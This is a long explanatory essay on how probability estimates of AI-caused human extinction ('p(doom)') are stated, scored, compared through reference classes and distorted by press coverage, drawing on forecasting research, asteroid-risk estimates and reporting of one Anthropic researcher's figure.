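People who want a yes or a no are likely to prefer forecasts close to 0 or 100 percent. Gideon Keren and Karl Halvor Teigen found this preference among lay people in their 2001 paper *Why Is p = .90 Better Than p = .70?* The preference makes some sense, because a forecast of 90 percent is easier to act on, but it rewards exaggeration. If a well-calibrated weather forecaster raised all her 70 percent forecasts of rain to 90, her audience might like her better, but about three in ten of those days would be dry instead of one in ten. An AI researcher whose honest estimate is 10 percent may likewise sound less satisfying than a colleague who says 99 percent or practically zero.

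People sometimes say "fifty-fifty" to mean that they have no idea. Surveys that ask for the chance of fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, often get suspiciously many answers of exactly 50. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, traced the excess to this use of the phrase in surveys that let people write in any number. The excess disappeared when the researchers offered a scale with the possible answers printed on it.

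Any pollster who asks the public for its own p(doom) will face this problem. If 80 people out of 100 answer 5 percent and the other 20 answer 50 because they don't know, the average is 14 percent, nearly three times the estimate of everyone who has an opinion, while the median is still 5. Listeners can also make the opposite mistake, and assume that a researcher who says 50 percent and means it doesn't know.

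### The 2016 election

On the morning of the 2016 US presidential election, the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight gave Hillary Clinton about a 71 percent chance of beating Donald Trump, the New York Times gave her 85 percent, and HuffPost gave her 98 percent. She lost, and many people concluded that the forecasters were all wrong. Some readers had mistaken her chance of winning for her share of the vote, but a reader who understood the number could still make the same mistake as Konold's students.

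The Brier score, a common way to score such forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Scores range from 0, the best, to 1, the worst. Because Clinton lost, FiveThirtyEight's 71 percent forecast that she would win scored 0.71² = 0.50, while the New York Times scored 0.72 and HuffPost 0.96. A 50 percent forecast would have scored 0.25, better than all three.

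A forecast's score on a single event depends heavily on luck. FiveThirtyEight gave Trump a 29 percent chance, so his win was weak evidence against its forecast. It was strong evidence against HuffPost's, which gave him 2 percent. By Bayes' rule, an observer who trusted the two equally beforehand should have trusted FiveThirtyEight over HuffPost by about 94 to 6 afterwards (0.29 against 0.02). Saying that "the forecasters were wrong" treats the two alike. FiveThirtyEight could also point to its record of past forecasts in politics and sport, published in 2019, in which events it had given about a 70 percent chance had happened about 70 percent of the time.

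The wording of a forecast can also affect how people judge it. In *Framing effect in evaluation of others' predictions* (Yeung, 2014), some people read that University A had a 70 percent chance of winning a football match, and others read that its opponent, B, had a 30 percent chance. A lost. The two forecasts are equivalent, and both have a Brier score of 0.49. Yet across seven experiments, people rated a forecast as more accurate when it named the outcome that occurred, even when they had seen both versions and agreed that they meant the same thing. The forecast that Clinton had a 71 percent chance of winning would probably have seemed more accurate after the election if it had been worded as a 29 percent chance for Trump.

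The same should hold for forecasts of extinction. If humanity is still here in 2036, "a 90 percent chance that we survive" will look like a good forecast and "a 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone" like a bad one, though they are the same forecast.

### Credibility after an unlikely event

In *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, Jenkins, Harris and Lark (2019) measured how much trust forecasters lose when an event they considered unlikely happens. In the first experiment, 291 people read a volcanologist's assessment of the chance that lava from an erupting volcano would flow 3.5 kilometres. Depending on the group, he called it "unlikely", gave it a "20% likelihood", or used both phrases, in one order or the other. Participants rated his knowledge and trustworthiness on five-point scales, then rated him again after learning that the lava had flowed further than 3.5 kilometres.

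The forecaster's credibility fell in every group, least when he had given only the number and most when he had said only "unlikely". Adding "20% likelihood" in brackets after the word did little to protect his credibility. The researchers attribute this to "unlikely" directing attention to the event not happening. In related studies, people who had to complete a sentence such as "It is unlikely that the floodwater will extend __ km" tended to pick a distance beyond any on the chart of possible outcomes, using "unlikely" for something with no chance of happening.

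Two more experiments, about floods and forest fires, compared "20%" with "10–30%" and "15–25%". The forecaster lost as much credibility when he gave a range as when he gave a single figure. By analogy, an AI researcher who says "5 to 20 percent" may not lose credibility by admitting she is unsure. However, these participants were good with numbers, and in the last experiment the less numerate half lost more trust in the forecaster than the rest did.

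Whether people read the forecast as a word or a number had little consistent effect on how much they said they would pay for insurance. Participants in the flood and fire studies named the most they would pay to insure belongings worth £5,000. After the disaster, when the same expert repeated the same forecast two years later, they offered £85 to £190 more on average, depending on the group. Offering more made some sense, since one bad outcome is some evidence that the risk was higher than 20 percent.

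People could live to judge a low-probability forecast of extinction only if extinction did not happen. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, tested how people judge forecasters both when a forecast event happens and when it doesn't. They confirmed that using numbers protects a forecaster when a low-probability event occurs, but found that forecasters who used words were judged more favorably when it didn't. For high-probability forecasts the format made no difference, which suggests that calling Clinton "likely" to win would not have protected the forecasters in 2016.

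If this result carries over, after a safe decade the public will think better of a researcher who called extinction "unlikely" than of one who said 10 percent. The first researcher may even have been more worried, because people on average take "unlikely" to mean about 20 percent. That would give researchers who care about their reputations a reason to stay vague.

### "It won't happen" and "they expect it to happen"

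By analogy with the weather and volcano studies, listeners could turn Hubinger's 10 percent into either of two opposite predictions.

A reader who reasons like Konold's students would notice that Hubinger's 10 percent is much closer to 0 than to 100 and take it as a no. She would conclude that even a worried insider thinks AI will not kill everyone. Hubinger does think survival is more likely, but the reader would be ignoring the one-in-ten chance he was warning about.

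Other listeners may conclude that he expects extinction. Jenkins (2018) notes in a conference poster on the volcano results that numbers tend to direct attention towards the event happening. Hubinger also gave the figure right after writing that AI "could" kill all humans, and a hurried reader can easily miss that word. In everyday talk, people who bring up a disaster unprompted usually think it is coming.

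If humanity is still here in 2036, the first of these listeners will think Hubinger was right and the second will think he was wrong. Both will be treating his estimate as a yes-or-no prediction, though it gave survival a 90 percent chance. The experiment proposed in the previous section could test for this with a version of Konold's question. After reading the researcher's statement, participants would say whether she will have been right or wrong if everyone is still alive in ten years, or choose "can't tell from this."

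### What a survived decade shows

In a *Financial Times* column from September 2026, the economist Tim Harford explains why the usual way of testing forecasters does not work for p(doom). The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has studied expert predictions for decades, found that many were too vague to check. His remedy was to tie each forecast to something measurable, set a deadline and wait. Harford writes that this "is not wholly satisfactory as a tactic" when the forecast is the death of all humans.

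Suppose one forecaster gives extinction within the decade a 10 percent chance, another gives it 1 percent, and you trust them equally. By Bayes' rule, your trust in each should change in proportion to the probability that forecaster gave to the actual outcome.

| | Says 10% | Says 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Trust before the decade | 50% | 50% |
| Trust if humanity survives | 47.6% | 52.4% |
| Trust if humanity goes extinct (with nobody left to update) | 90.9% | 9.1% |
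| Brier score if humanity survives | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Brier score if humanity goes extinct | 0.81 | 0.9801 |

The 47.6 percent comes from 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.99). After ten years of waiting, your trust has moved by only 2.4 points, about as little as in the earlier comparison of 10 percent with 0.1. Both Brier scores are close to perfect, though they look more decisive because one is a hundred times the other. A third forecaster who had said 0 percent without thinking about it would have scored exactly 0, the best possible score.

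A single outcome can give the less accurate forecaster the better score. Suppose the true chance of human extinction is 10 percent, and one forecaster says 1 percent while another says 10 percent. In the nine cases out of ten where humanity survives, the first forecaster's Brier score is better by about 0.01. In the case where it doesn't, her score is worse by 0.17. The second forecaster has the better average, 0.090 to 0.098 (lower is better), but only because of the case in which everyone is dead.

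Repeating the test would take too long to help. If both forecasters gave the same figures for every new decade, humanity would have to survive 31 decades, or 310 years, before you put the chance that the first forecaster is right below 5 percent. If she were right, humanity would have only about a 4 percent chance of lasting that long.

One safe decade does not refute a 10 percent forecast of doom, but it doesn't confirm it either, because forecasters who said 1 percent or 0.01 percent were even more confident of survival. Survival may also be partly a result of the warning. If companies and governments take a 10 percent risk seriously and reduce it to 2 percent, the original estimate could have been correct when it was made.

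### Whether such a forecast is empty

The objection that a forecast has no content if ten safe years can't count against it applies much more to small probabilities than to large ones. If you trusted two forecasters equally, and one put the chance of extinction within the decade at 99 percent and the other at 10 percent, a safe decade would leave the first with about 1 percent of your trust. But a safe decade would barely help you choose between forecasts of 10 percent and 1 percent.

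It is easier to compare those two forecasters if you know why they disagree. Suppose the first gets her 10 percent from a 50 percent chance that superintelligence arrives this decade and a 20 percent chance that it then kills everyone. The second might agree about the danger but give superintelligence only a 5 percent chance of arriving this decade. If you trusted them equally at first and superintelligence arrived, your trust in the first forecaster would rise from 50 to 91 percent before anyone knew how it would turn out. If the decade passed without it, your trust in her would fall to about 34 percent.

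The second forecaster could instead agree with the first about when superintelligence will arrive but put the danger from it at 2 percent. Its arrival would then give you no reason to change how much you trust either of them, since both had given it the same chance. Even if it arrived and everybody survived the decade, your trust in the first would fall only to 45 percent. Two people can therefore state the same p(doom) when one forecast is much easier to check than the other, and the number alone doesn't show that difference.

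People can also examine the reasons behind an estimate. One of Hubinger's was the lack of an alignment plan. If Anthropic published one, and independent researchers tested it and found that it worked, his estimate should fall. If his estimate stayed the same, his colleagues could fairly ask what it had been based on. Neither result would show whether 10 percent had been the right number, but a person who never changes his estimate when his reasons for it change deserves less attention.

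The track record that a forecaster brings to p(doom) can include events without a close precedent. *Communicating Uncertainty*, Baruch Fischhoff's essay in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a survey from the autumn of 2005, when bird flu was spreading. Researchers asked public health and technology experts for the probability that the H5N1 virus would begin to pass efficiently between humans within three years. By 2008 it had not begun to do so, and anyone could compare the experts' answers with that outcome. We can learn little about any expert from one such result, for the same reasons as with one election, but we could learn a good deal from forty. Fischhoff argues that unless experts state their confidence explicitly and others check it against experience, nobody can know whether to discount that confidence.

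Forecasters have also begun giving odds on smaller AI disasters, some of which would leave people alive to check the forecasts. How much a good record on any of these events should increase trust in someone's p(doom) depends on whether extinction by AI belongs in the same reference class.

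## Which reference class AI extinction could belong to

Every event belongs to many reference classes, and the classes rarely have the same frequency. The English logician John Venn described this difficulty in *The Logic of Chance* in 1866, and philosophers now call it the reference class problem. It affects ordinary events as well as unprecedented ones.

### One driver, four rates

Suppose an insurer wants to know how likely Anna is to make a claim next year. She is 22, lives in a quiet market town and drives a small hatchback. Last year's records give these (invented) counts.

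| Class | Drivers | Claims | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 | 20,000 | 2,400 | 12% |
| Lives in Anna's town | 10,000 | 400 | 4% |
| Drives Anna's model of car | 30,000 | 1,800 | 6% |
| All three | 40 | 3 | 7.5% |

All four counts are correct and Anna belongs in every row, so her chance of a claim could be 12, 4, 6 or 7.5 percent. The last row uses everything the insurer knows about her, but three claims among 40 drivers are compatible, at the 95 percent level, with a true rate from about 2 to 20 percent. Each further detail makes the class a better match for Anna but leaves fewer drivers to count.

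The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This rule is sensible but doesn't always give one answer. The insurer might have good statistics for 22-year-olds in Anna's town and for 22-year-olds with her car, but none for people in both groups. Neither class contains the other, so the rule doesn't settle which one to use.

An insurer can tolerate the reference class problem because its premiums only have to cover its drivers' total claims. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues more generally that predicting many individual probabilities at once eases the problem, but that statistical tools can't solve it for any one individual. A forecast of human extinction concerns a single case, so it lacks the advantage of predicting many at once.

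Hájek (2007) argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the problem affects credences like Hubinger's as well as frequencies. If any consistent set of beliefs is acceptable, Anna's insurer can avoid the problem by believing whatever it likes about her, but then nobody has a reason to be guided by its number. If its credence has to be based on evidence, the insurer must decide whether to go by her age, her town or her car. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) similarly concludes that calling a probability a credence leaves open which objective facts ought to constrain it.

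Hájek proposed treating every probability as conditional. Anna's chance of a claim is 12 percent given her age and 4 percent given her town, and these don't contradict each other. He conceded that this leaves a practical problem, since the insurer still has to charge her one premium.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cite the lack of a reference class as a reason for governments not to use p(doom). They argue that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If it wants to stop companies from releasing open AI models because of a probability of extinction, for example, somebody has to be able to justify that probability to a sceptic. They see only three ways to do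 so: induction, deduction and subjective judgement.

Induction means estimating from past cases, as the insurer does. People have proposed several classes for AI extinction, including the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is evidence about whether someone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which is where most of the uncertainty lies.

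Deduction means working out a probability from a model of how the event comes about. In one Sherlock Holmes story, for example, a man searches for a jewel hidden in one of six busts of Napoleon. Holmes has worked out what the man is doing, so he can put the chance of catching him on a particular stakeout at exactly two-thirds. Nobody understands superintelligence that well. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that the amount matches the human brain's, but these estimates rest on shaky assumptions about the brain and don't cover whether people would stay in control.

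That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, and judgements differ widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) spent months trying to change each other's minds. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 3 percent, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent. The median superforecaster said 0.38 percent, and three-quarters of them said 1 percent or less. Few participants changed their estimates much. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found speculation of the kind anyone might offer, with no quantitative models behind it.

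Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the lack of a reference class is "a matter of degree, not kind", since no event has a single correct class. For a coin toss, past experience is an excellent guide. For car accidents, they suggest, the estimate might shift by 20 percent depending on the data chosen, which an insurer can tolerate. Political events are harder. Philip Tetlock has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro looked unique in 2015 but could also count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI extinction lacks a suitable reference class to a much greater degree.

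The concession makes their argument easier to believe but less decisive. Induction would be useless if AI extinction had no reference class at all, but it has poor ones, so somebody has to judge how poor they are. A person who thinks the fate of other species is a decent guide to ours has not made a logical mistake.

One reader objected in the comments that uncertainty applies to both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction, which is also a forecast about an event without a good reference class. They answer in a footnote that people who want to restrict freedom carry the burden of proof. This may be a good rule for a liberal state, but it doesn't show that the risk is low. Somebody who believes Hubinger would add that building a machine with a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone also interferes with other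 people's freedom.

Narayanan and Kapoor republished the essay in 2026 because p(doom) was by then shaping public debate far more. They clarified that they object to forecasts of extinction in particular, and that they do not think forecasters mean to mislead anyone. They favour numerical forecasts in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute on a long-running panel that makes forecasts about AI.

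### Counting anyway

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff tried to estimate what the candidate classes imply about artificial general intelligence (AGI) that surpasses humans. He collected dozens of rates from several kinds of class and averaged them within each kind, giving less weight to those he thought less plausible. Four of his results for the chance of human extinction in the first fifty years are below.

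| Reference class | What he counted or estimated | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a more capable species | Share of other species that died out | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
| Inventions that seemed threatening | Inventions that wiped out humanity (none so far) | 0.61 to 6.33% | 3.9% |
| Existing AI systems | Serious incidents, extrapolated to one that kills 8 billion people | 0 to 0.104% | 0.07% |
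| Other alleged extinction threats | Risk from asteroids, supernovas, biological weapons and so on | 0 to 0.056% | 0.005% |

The highest average is more than a thousand times the lowest, and those two rows are the classes he trusts most.

The estimates within the species class vary largely because of which species are treated as comparable to superhuman AI. About half of all species of megafauna (large animals such as mammoths) went extinct shortly after humans arrived. If humans are the only comparable species, the rate is 50 percent. But humans are one of eight species of great ape, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows the other seven have not wiped out anything, so the average rate for great apes is about 6 percent. Humans are also one of roughly 450 primate species, and the average rate for primates is 0.1 percent. All three rates are based on the same megafauna extinctions. Choosing between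 them requires knowing whether a superhuman AI would be more like a human or a typical monkey, which is much the same question as whether it would be dangerous.

With inventions, the trouble is that the count is zero. To get a rate out of a zero, a statistician has to say what she would have believed before seeing any data. Freitas-Groff uses a standard starting point, a Beta(½, ½) prior, under which

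estimated chance that the next invention is fatal = 0.5 / (n + 1)

after n threatening inventions that turned out not to be. A list of 81 inventions gives 0.61 percent, the bottom of his range, and a list of seven gives about 6 percent, near the top. So the answer depends on how many inventions somebody decides to call threatening. It also depends on the starting point. Another common choice, which treats every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely beforehand, gives 1 / (n + 2), and that doubles the figure for the longer list to 1.2 percent.

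Using other alleged threats as the reference class gives low estimates partly because most of those threats are natural events. Freitas-Groff notes that, unlike an asteroid, a superhuman AI might act on purpose and so be more dangerous.

All these figures assume that superhuman AI exists, while Hubinger's estimate also has to allow for the chance that it doesn't arrive within the decade. For the first ten years after arrival, the species class averages 1.6 percent, with a highest value of 16.5 percent, so a figure above 10 percent is towards the top of the range for even the most alarming of these four classes.

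Critics call this kind of exercise "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep returning a class that suits it. Freitas-Groff accepts that this happens but doesn't think it defeats the exercise. Some classes are more plausible than others, and the exercise shows which comparison a person has to rely on to reach a high or a low number. Two people who disagree about p(doom) can find out, for example, that they disagree about whether the extinction of mammoths is a good comparison. But he concludes that the chance of extinction by 2070 could be anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, and he asks readers not to treat these numbers as final.

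### Asteroids

The risk of extinction from an asteroid should be much easier to estimate than the risk from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor treat asteroids as the exception among extinction risks because the system is purely physical. Astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts, and since impacts become rarer with size in a regular way, they can extrapolate to impacts larger than anyone has witnessed.

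Yet estimates for asteroids differ widely too. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of extinction by asteroid over the next century at one in a million. In a 2023 article for The Conversation, Steven Stern, a data scientist at Bond University, compared this with an estimate by the French scientist Jean-Marc Salotti, which Stern gave as one in 300 million.

The gap is larger in the original paper. Salotti (2022), in *Humanity extinction by asteroid impact*, put the probability of a giant impact at between 0.03 and 0.3 per billion years, or about one in 300 million to one in 30 million per century. He wrote that the risk for the next hundred years is much smaller than this average, because astronomers know of no giant asteroid near the Earth, and one would normally take millions of years to get here from further out. He thought the greatest threat came from giant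 comets, which could arrive with little warning, and put the chance of such an impact in the next century at 2.2 in a trillion. Ord's figure is about 450,000 times higher.

Much of the difference comes from definitions. Salotti means an object about 100 kilometres across, which could boil off the top 200 metres of the oceans. He thinks some people would find safe places after an impact by a 10-kilometre object, the size of the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs, whereas Ord counts an object of that size as a threat to human survival. The choice of reference class matters as well, because the next hundred years are both "an average century" and "a century that begins with no giant asteroid nearby". Salotti also extrapolated from craters on the Moon with two published formulas and got 0.37 giant impacts per billion years from one and 0.03 from the other, because there are so few giant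 craters to fit a formula to.

Ord and Salotti could settle most of their disagreement by agreeing on an asteroid size and a starting point, but forecasters of AI extinction would have no past cases to count even if they agreed on every definition. Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers pointed out a further difference. We can ask how likely an asteroid is to hit us if nobody does anything, but there is no obvious equivalent for AI, because AI exists only if people build it, and companies try to make their products controllable for ordinary commercial reasons.

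Stern suggests that numbers like Ord's can still work as a ranking. Ord puts extinction by asteroid at one in a million, by climate change at one in a thousand and by unaligned AI at one in ten. Readers can see that Ord worries far more about AI than about the other two, even if they believe none of the figures. Stern would rank AI much lower, and no record exists that could show who is right.

### Alexander's defence of one-off probabilities

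Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks it is fine to give probabilities for events that happen only once. In *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024), he compares a fair coin, a coin that you suspect is biased towards an unknown side, and a process you know nothing about. He has sorted the outcomes of that process into two bins and arbitrarily labelled one "heads" without telling you which. The chance of heads is 50 percent in all three cases, although you know a lot about the fair coin and almost nothing about the mystery process. On his view, a probability describes the balance between outcomes, and how much evidence is behind it is a separate question you can ask.

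This is a good answer to anyone who says Hubinger has no right to give a number because he knows so little, but it doesn't help much in choosing the number. Alexander says somebody with zero knowledge about whether AI can destroy the world should say 50 percent. In his mystery case, 50 percent is right because you can't tell which bin got the label, but nobody assigned the label "doom" that way. And if you divide the future into three outcomes (AI destroys the world, AI changes little, AI makes life much better), the same reasoning gives doom 33 percent. Hájek made this point about probabilities that come from counting equally possible cases, which change with how you divide up the cases.

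Alexander doesn't think anyone is that ignorant. He writes that we know most technologies don't destroy the world, so the estimate should start low. AI seems more likely to do it than a new way of cracking walnuts, so the estimate should then go up. This method starts with Freitas-Groff's class of inventions and then makes an adjustment, whose size is a matter of judgement.

Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with an essay by Alexander on this subject. They don't object in principle to probabilities for unique events, but they think these particular estimates are too unreliable to base laws on. Alexander says that he holds probabilities about AI more lightly than probabilities about politics or Mars landings, but that a number is still the clearest way to express a lightly held opinion. Both positions can be true, because a figure can be the clearest statement of what Hubinger thinks and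 still be a poor basis for a law.

### A forecaster's past forecasts as the class

Alexander also describes a reference class that does exist for one-off events, which is a forecaster's past predictions. Suppose Samotsvety, a forecasting team with an excellent record, gives a 17 percent chance that Joe Biden will be impeached. We can't count past Biden presidencies, but we can count the many past occasions on which Samotsvety said 17 percent. The team is well calibrated, so about 17 percent of those forecasts came true, and the one-off credence therefore has a frequency behind it. An oil trader who relies on the team's numbers will do better in the long run than one who picks numbers at random.

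This is convincing for the kinds of questions Samotsvety usually answers. For extinction, the reference class problem returns, because we have to choose which past forecasts to judge a forecaster by. Imagine a forecaster who has said "10 percent" a thousand times and seen the event happen a hundred times, so that her 10 percent forecasts are perfectly calibrated. Of these forecasts, 900 were about politics, and the event happened in 72 of them (8 percent). The other 100 were about new technology, and the event happened in 28 (28 percent). Now she gives a 10 percent chance to something about AI. Going by her overall record, we would take the number at face value, but going by her record on technology, we would nearly triple it. Neither record includes anything like the end of humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine an accurate election forecaster who announces, without evidence, that aliens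 will land within a year, and whose record on elections would not persuade anyone to believe him.

They also argue that a track record can hardly show whether someone habitually overrates rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 percent. With a common scoring method, each would have to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts before the better one could be expected to come out ahead. The number is so large partly because they assume that the two answer different questions and that only one question in a hundred is about something with a chance below 1 percent. If both answered the same 1,000 questions, with true chances spread evenly between 0 and 1 percent, about five of the events would happen, while the second forecaster's answers would imply ten, which would usually be enough to tell the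 two apart. So people can be tested on events with a chance somewhere near 1 percent, but for chances around one in a million, the test would take millions of questions.

Using forecasters' track records as the reference class favors a low estimate. Of the participants in the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters had the best track records, and their median probability of extinction by AI this century was 0.38 percent, far below Hubinger's figure for a single decade. Those forecasts are now about four years old, and the superforecasters disagreed widely among themselves.

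### Smaller disasters as the class

Another way around the problem is to collect a record of AI disasters smaller than extinction, which people would survive and could record. Tetlock is part of a new project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook. As Harford describes it, AI forecasters estimate how likely AI is to cause disasters of different sizes, from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to the death of a tenth of the world's population. They put the chance that AI kills about a billion people at less than 0.5 percent by 2030 and less than 5 percent by 2050. They put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 8.5 percent by 2050.

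These forecasts can be compared with Hubinger's even though they cover different events and dates. Any event that kills everyone also kills a tenth of everyone, so extinction can't be more likely than the smaller catastrophe. If the chance of the smaller catastrophe by 2050 is below 5 percent, the chance of extinction by AI by 2036 must be below 5 percent too. Hubinger puts it above 10 percent, so at least one of these numbers is badly off, and different definitions don't explain the gap.

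Researchers could also extrapolate from the smaller AI disasters to estimate the chance of extinction, as they do with small impacts for asteroids, but the result would depend on the rule they used. Suppose that AI disasters with at least 1,000 deaths turn out to happen once a decade. Extinction would kill eight million times that number. If the frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, the chance of extinction is about one in eight million per decade. If it falls with the square root of the number of deaths, the chance is about one in 2,800. A handful of disasters would not show which rule is right. Freitas-Groff tried this kind of extrapolation from incidents with existing AI systems, and in his own note on it he described the fit as tenuous and poor.

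Small asteroids are a fair sample of large ones because they obey the same physics, but AI accidents may not be a fair sample of what Hubinger worries about, which is a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet. If he is right, AI could have an excellent safety record until shortly before it kills everyone, and forecasters who predicted that record would look very good. The project can still show who understands AI accidents, and it should catch people who predict a disaster every year. It can settle the argument about extinction only if extinction would be a bigger version of the accidents that come before it.

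### Hinton's bus

Researchers often explain p(doom) to the public using a reference class from everyday life. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, has explained his estimate of 10 to 20 percent using a Peruvian bus line with a known record of robberies.

Suppose that robbers held up 15 of a bus line's last 100 buses. A traveller who hears that the risk of robbery is 15 percent knows that this means 15 percent of journeys. Passengers on those buses came home and reported the robberies, and the next journey will be much like the earlier ones, on the same roads with the same robbers. She can refine the estimate by checking whether the robberies happened at night. She can also take another line, or go anyway and leave her watch at home. With AI, there are no earlier trials to count, nobody would survive an extinction to report it, and people who don't want to take the risk are exposed to it anyway.

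The comparison helps people decide how to respond to such a risk. Most people would think hard before boarding that bus, and anyone who believes Hinton's figure should take AI at least as seriously, since they could lose far more than a watch. But it also gives listeners the impression that he got his number the way the traveller got hers. Axios's Boeing comparison has the same effect, because people know that safety engineers test aircraft and investigators study every crash.

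A closer analogy is a bus that nobody has ridden, on a road that nobody has driven. A passenger might still have good reasons to be afraid, for example if the mechanic said he had no plan for the brakes, which is roughly what Hubinger said about alignment. She could express her fear as a percentage, but she couldn't calculate it from how often past trips had crashed. Hinton doesn't claim to have made that kind of calculation either, since he calls all such estimates wild guesses.

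## How a personal estimate comes to be read as a measurement

Researchers can be much more tentative when they explain how they arrived at a p(doom) than the number alone suggests, but most readers never see the explanation. Journalists shorten the researcher's statement before it reaches the public, sometimes more than once, and the words that marked the figure as one person's opinion are easy to cut.

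### How researchers arrive at a figure

Geoffrey Irving is a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models for dangers. In a Time essay, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) put the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 percent. In remarks that the Ukrainian news site Glavred took from the British Express, he said that after years of thinking he had settled on a range of 10 to 90 percent. He didn't trust himself to say where in that range the risk lay, so he decided that the honest thing was to take the middle.

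Averaging a range is reasonable. A person who gives equal weight to every figure between 10 and 90 percent has an average of 50, and she needs only that average to decide on a single bet. But the middle of a range depends on how it is calculated. Suppose two researchers both think the risk is between 1 and 50 percent. One takes the ordinary midpoint, 25.5 percent. The other converts the two ends to odds, 1 to 99 and 1 to 1. Their geometric mean is about 1 to 10, or a probability of about 9 percent. Irving's range gives 50 percent by either method because it is symmetrical around 50.

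A p(doom) of 50 percent, reported alone, also doesn't show how much new evidence could change it. Suppose a researcher thinks alignment is equally likely to be easy, with a 10 percent risk of doom, or hard, with a 90 percent risk. Her p(doom) is 50 percent. Then someone publishes a result that is nine times as likely if alignment is easy as if it is hard. She now gives the easy case a 90 percent chance, and her p(doom) drops to 18 percent (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 90). A colleague who also reported 50 percent, but who put the risk at 50 percent in both cases, wouldn't change his estimate.

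According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a Newsroom America digest of the Time essay, Irving told readers that he was not claiming precision and wanted to point out how many basic debates about AI safety remain open. The digest's headline gives only the 50 percent figure.

Some people give their estimates to two decimal places. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Liam Robins raised his estimate from the 3.38 percent he had published a little over a year earlier. Readers may take the decimals as a sign that he counted or measured something, but the second decimal adds nothing useful to an estimate that can rise by 14 points in about a year.

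Multiplying rough guesses produces decimals like these. In an invented example, someone guesses a 67 percent chance of superintelligence, a 52 percent chance that it then escapes human control, and a 50 percent chance that it then kills everyone. The product is exactly 17.42 percent. Changing the last guess to 40 percent lowers the product to about 14 percent.

Philosophers have tried to do this kind of multiplication more carefully. In *AI Survival Stories*, Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne describe several ways humanity could survive, all of which would have to fail for AI to destroy it. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, compares their model with the "Swiss cheese" picture that safety engineers use, where an accident has to pass through a hole in every layer of protection. He argues that someone with no idea how strong the layers are should end up with a higher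 p(doom) than they might first suppose, because of how the layers relate to each other. For example, four layers that each have a 50 percent chance of failing give a 6 percent chance of doom if the failures are independent. If the first failure raises the chance of each later one to 70 percent, the result is 17 percent. Grossi also separates risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they don't. Although the multiplication in such a model is exact, every number that goes into it for AI is a guess.

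### How the press changed Hubinger's figure

Hubinger gave his estimate as a personal view ("I personally think"), with a lower limit (">10%") and a deadline ("within the next decade"). He named the event in the previous sentence, where he wrote that AI "could kill all humans". Anybody reporting the estimate in one line had to combine the two sentences, and most people who did so got it slightly wrong.

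CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes Hubinger in full in the article, but its headline omits the deadline and keeps "could". Read literally, a 10 percent chance that AI *could* kill everyone is a 10 percent chance that it becomes able to, and the chance that it then does so would be lower. Hubinger presumably meant the chance that it happens. The headline of PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026) puts quotation marks around a joined sentence that he never wrote. British newspapers often use quotation marks this way to attribute a claim to someone else, though not every reader will know that. Financial Express' *AI could kill all humans* puts a similar sentence in quotation marks and gives his actual words one paragraph later.

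Other reports changed the estimate's wording or its source. The British radio station Gaydio replaced Hubinger's "I personally think" with "there is", beginning its story "There is a more than 10% chance" and crediting a top safety researcher only at the end of the sentence. It also reported that the politician Darren Jones cited Hubinger's comments the same week in a letter calling for a multinational treaty on AI. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* credits Hubinger, but the summary at the top credits "AI safety researchers at Anthropic". The Canadian site L'Express attributed the estimate to Jacob Coxon, whose resignation Hubinger was responding to, and dropped "more than".

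Press coverage also changed the deadline. The summary in the Los Angeles Times uses "this decade" where the article uses "within the next decade". A columnist in The Irish Times went further, asking why anyone should pay into a pension when there is a more than 10 percent chance that everyone will be dead by the next football World Cup, in 2030. The column credits the forecast to a "whistleblower" at Anthropic. The columnist seems to have combined Coxon, who resigned and spoke of the end of the decade, with Hubinger, who gave the number and still worked there.

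| Version | Whose estimate | Chance | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger's post | his own | more than 10% | within the next decade |
| CBS News, headline | an Anthropic researcher's | more than 10% | none |
| Gaydio, first line | "There is", according to a top safety researcher | more than 10% | next decade |
| Los Angeles Times, summary | Anthropic safety researchers' | more than 10% | this decade |
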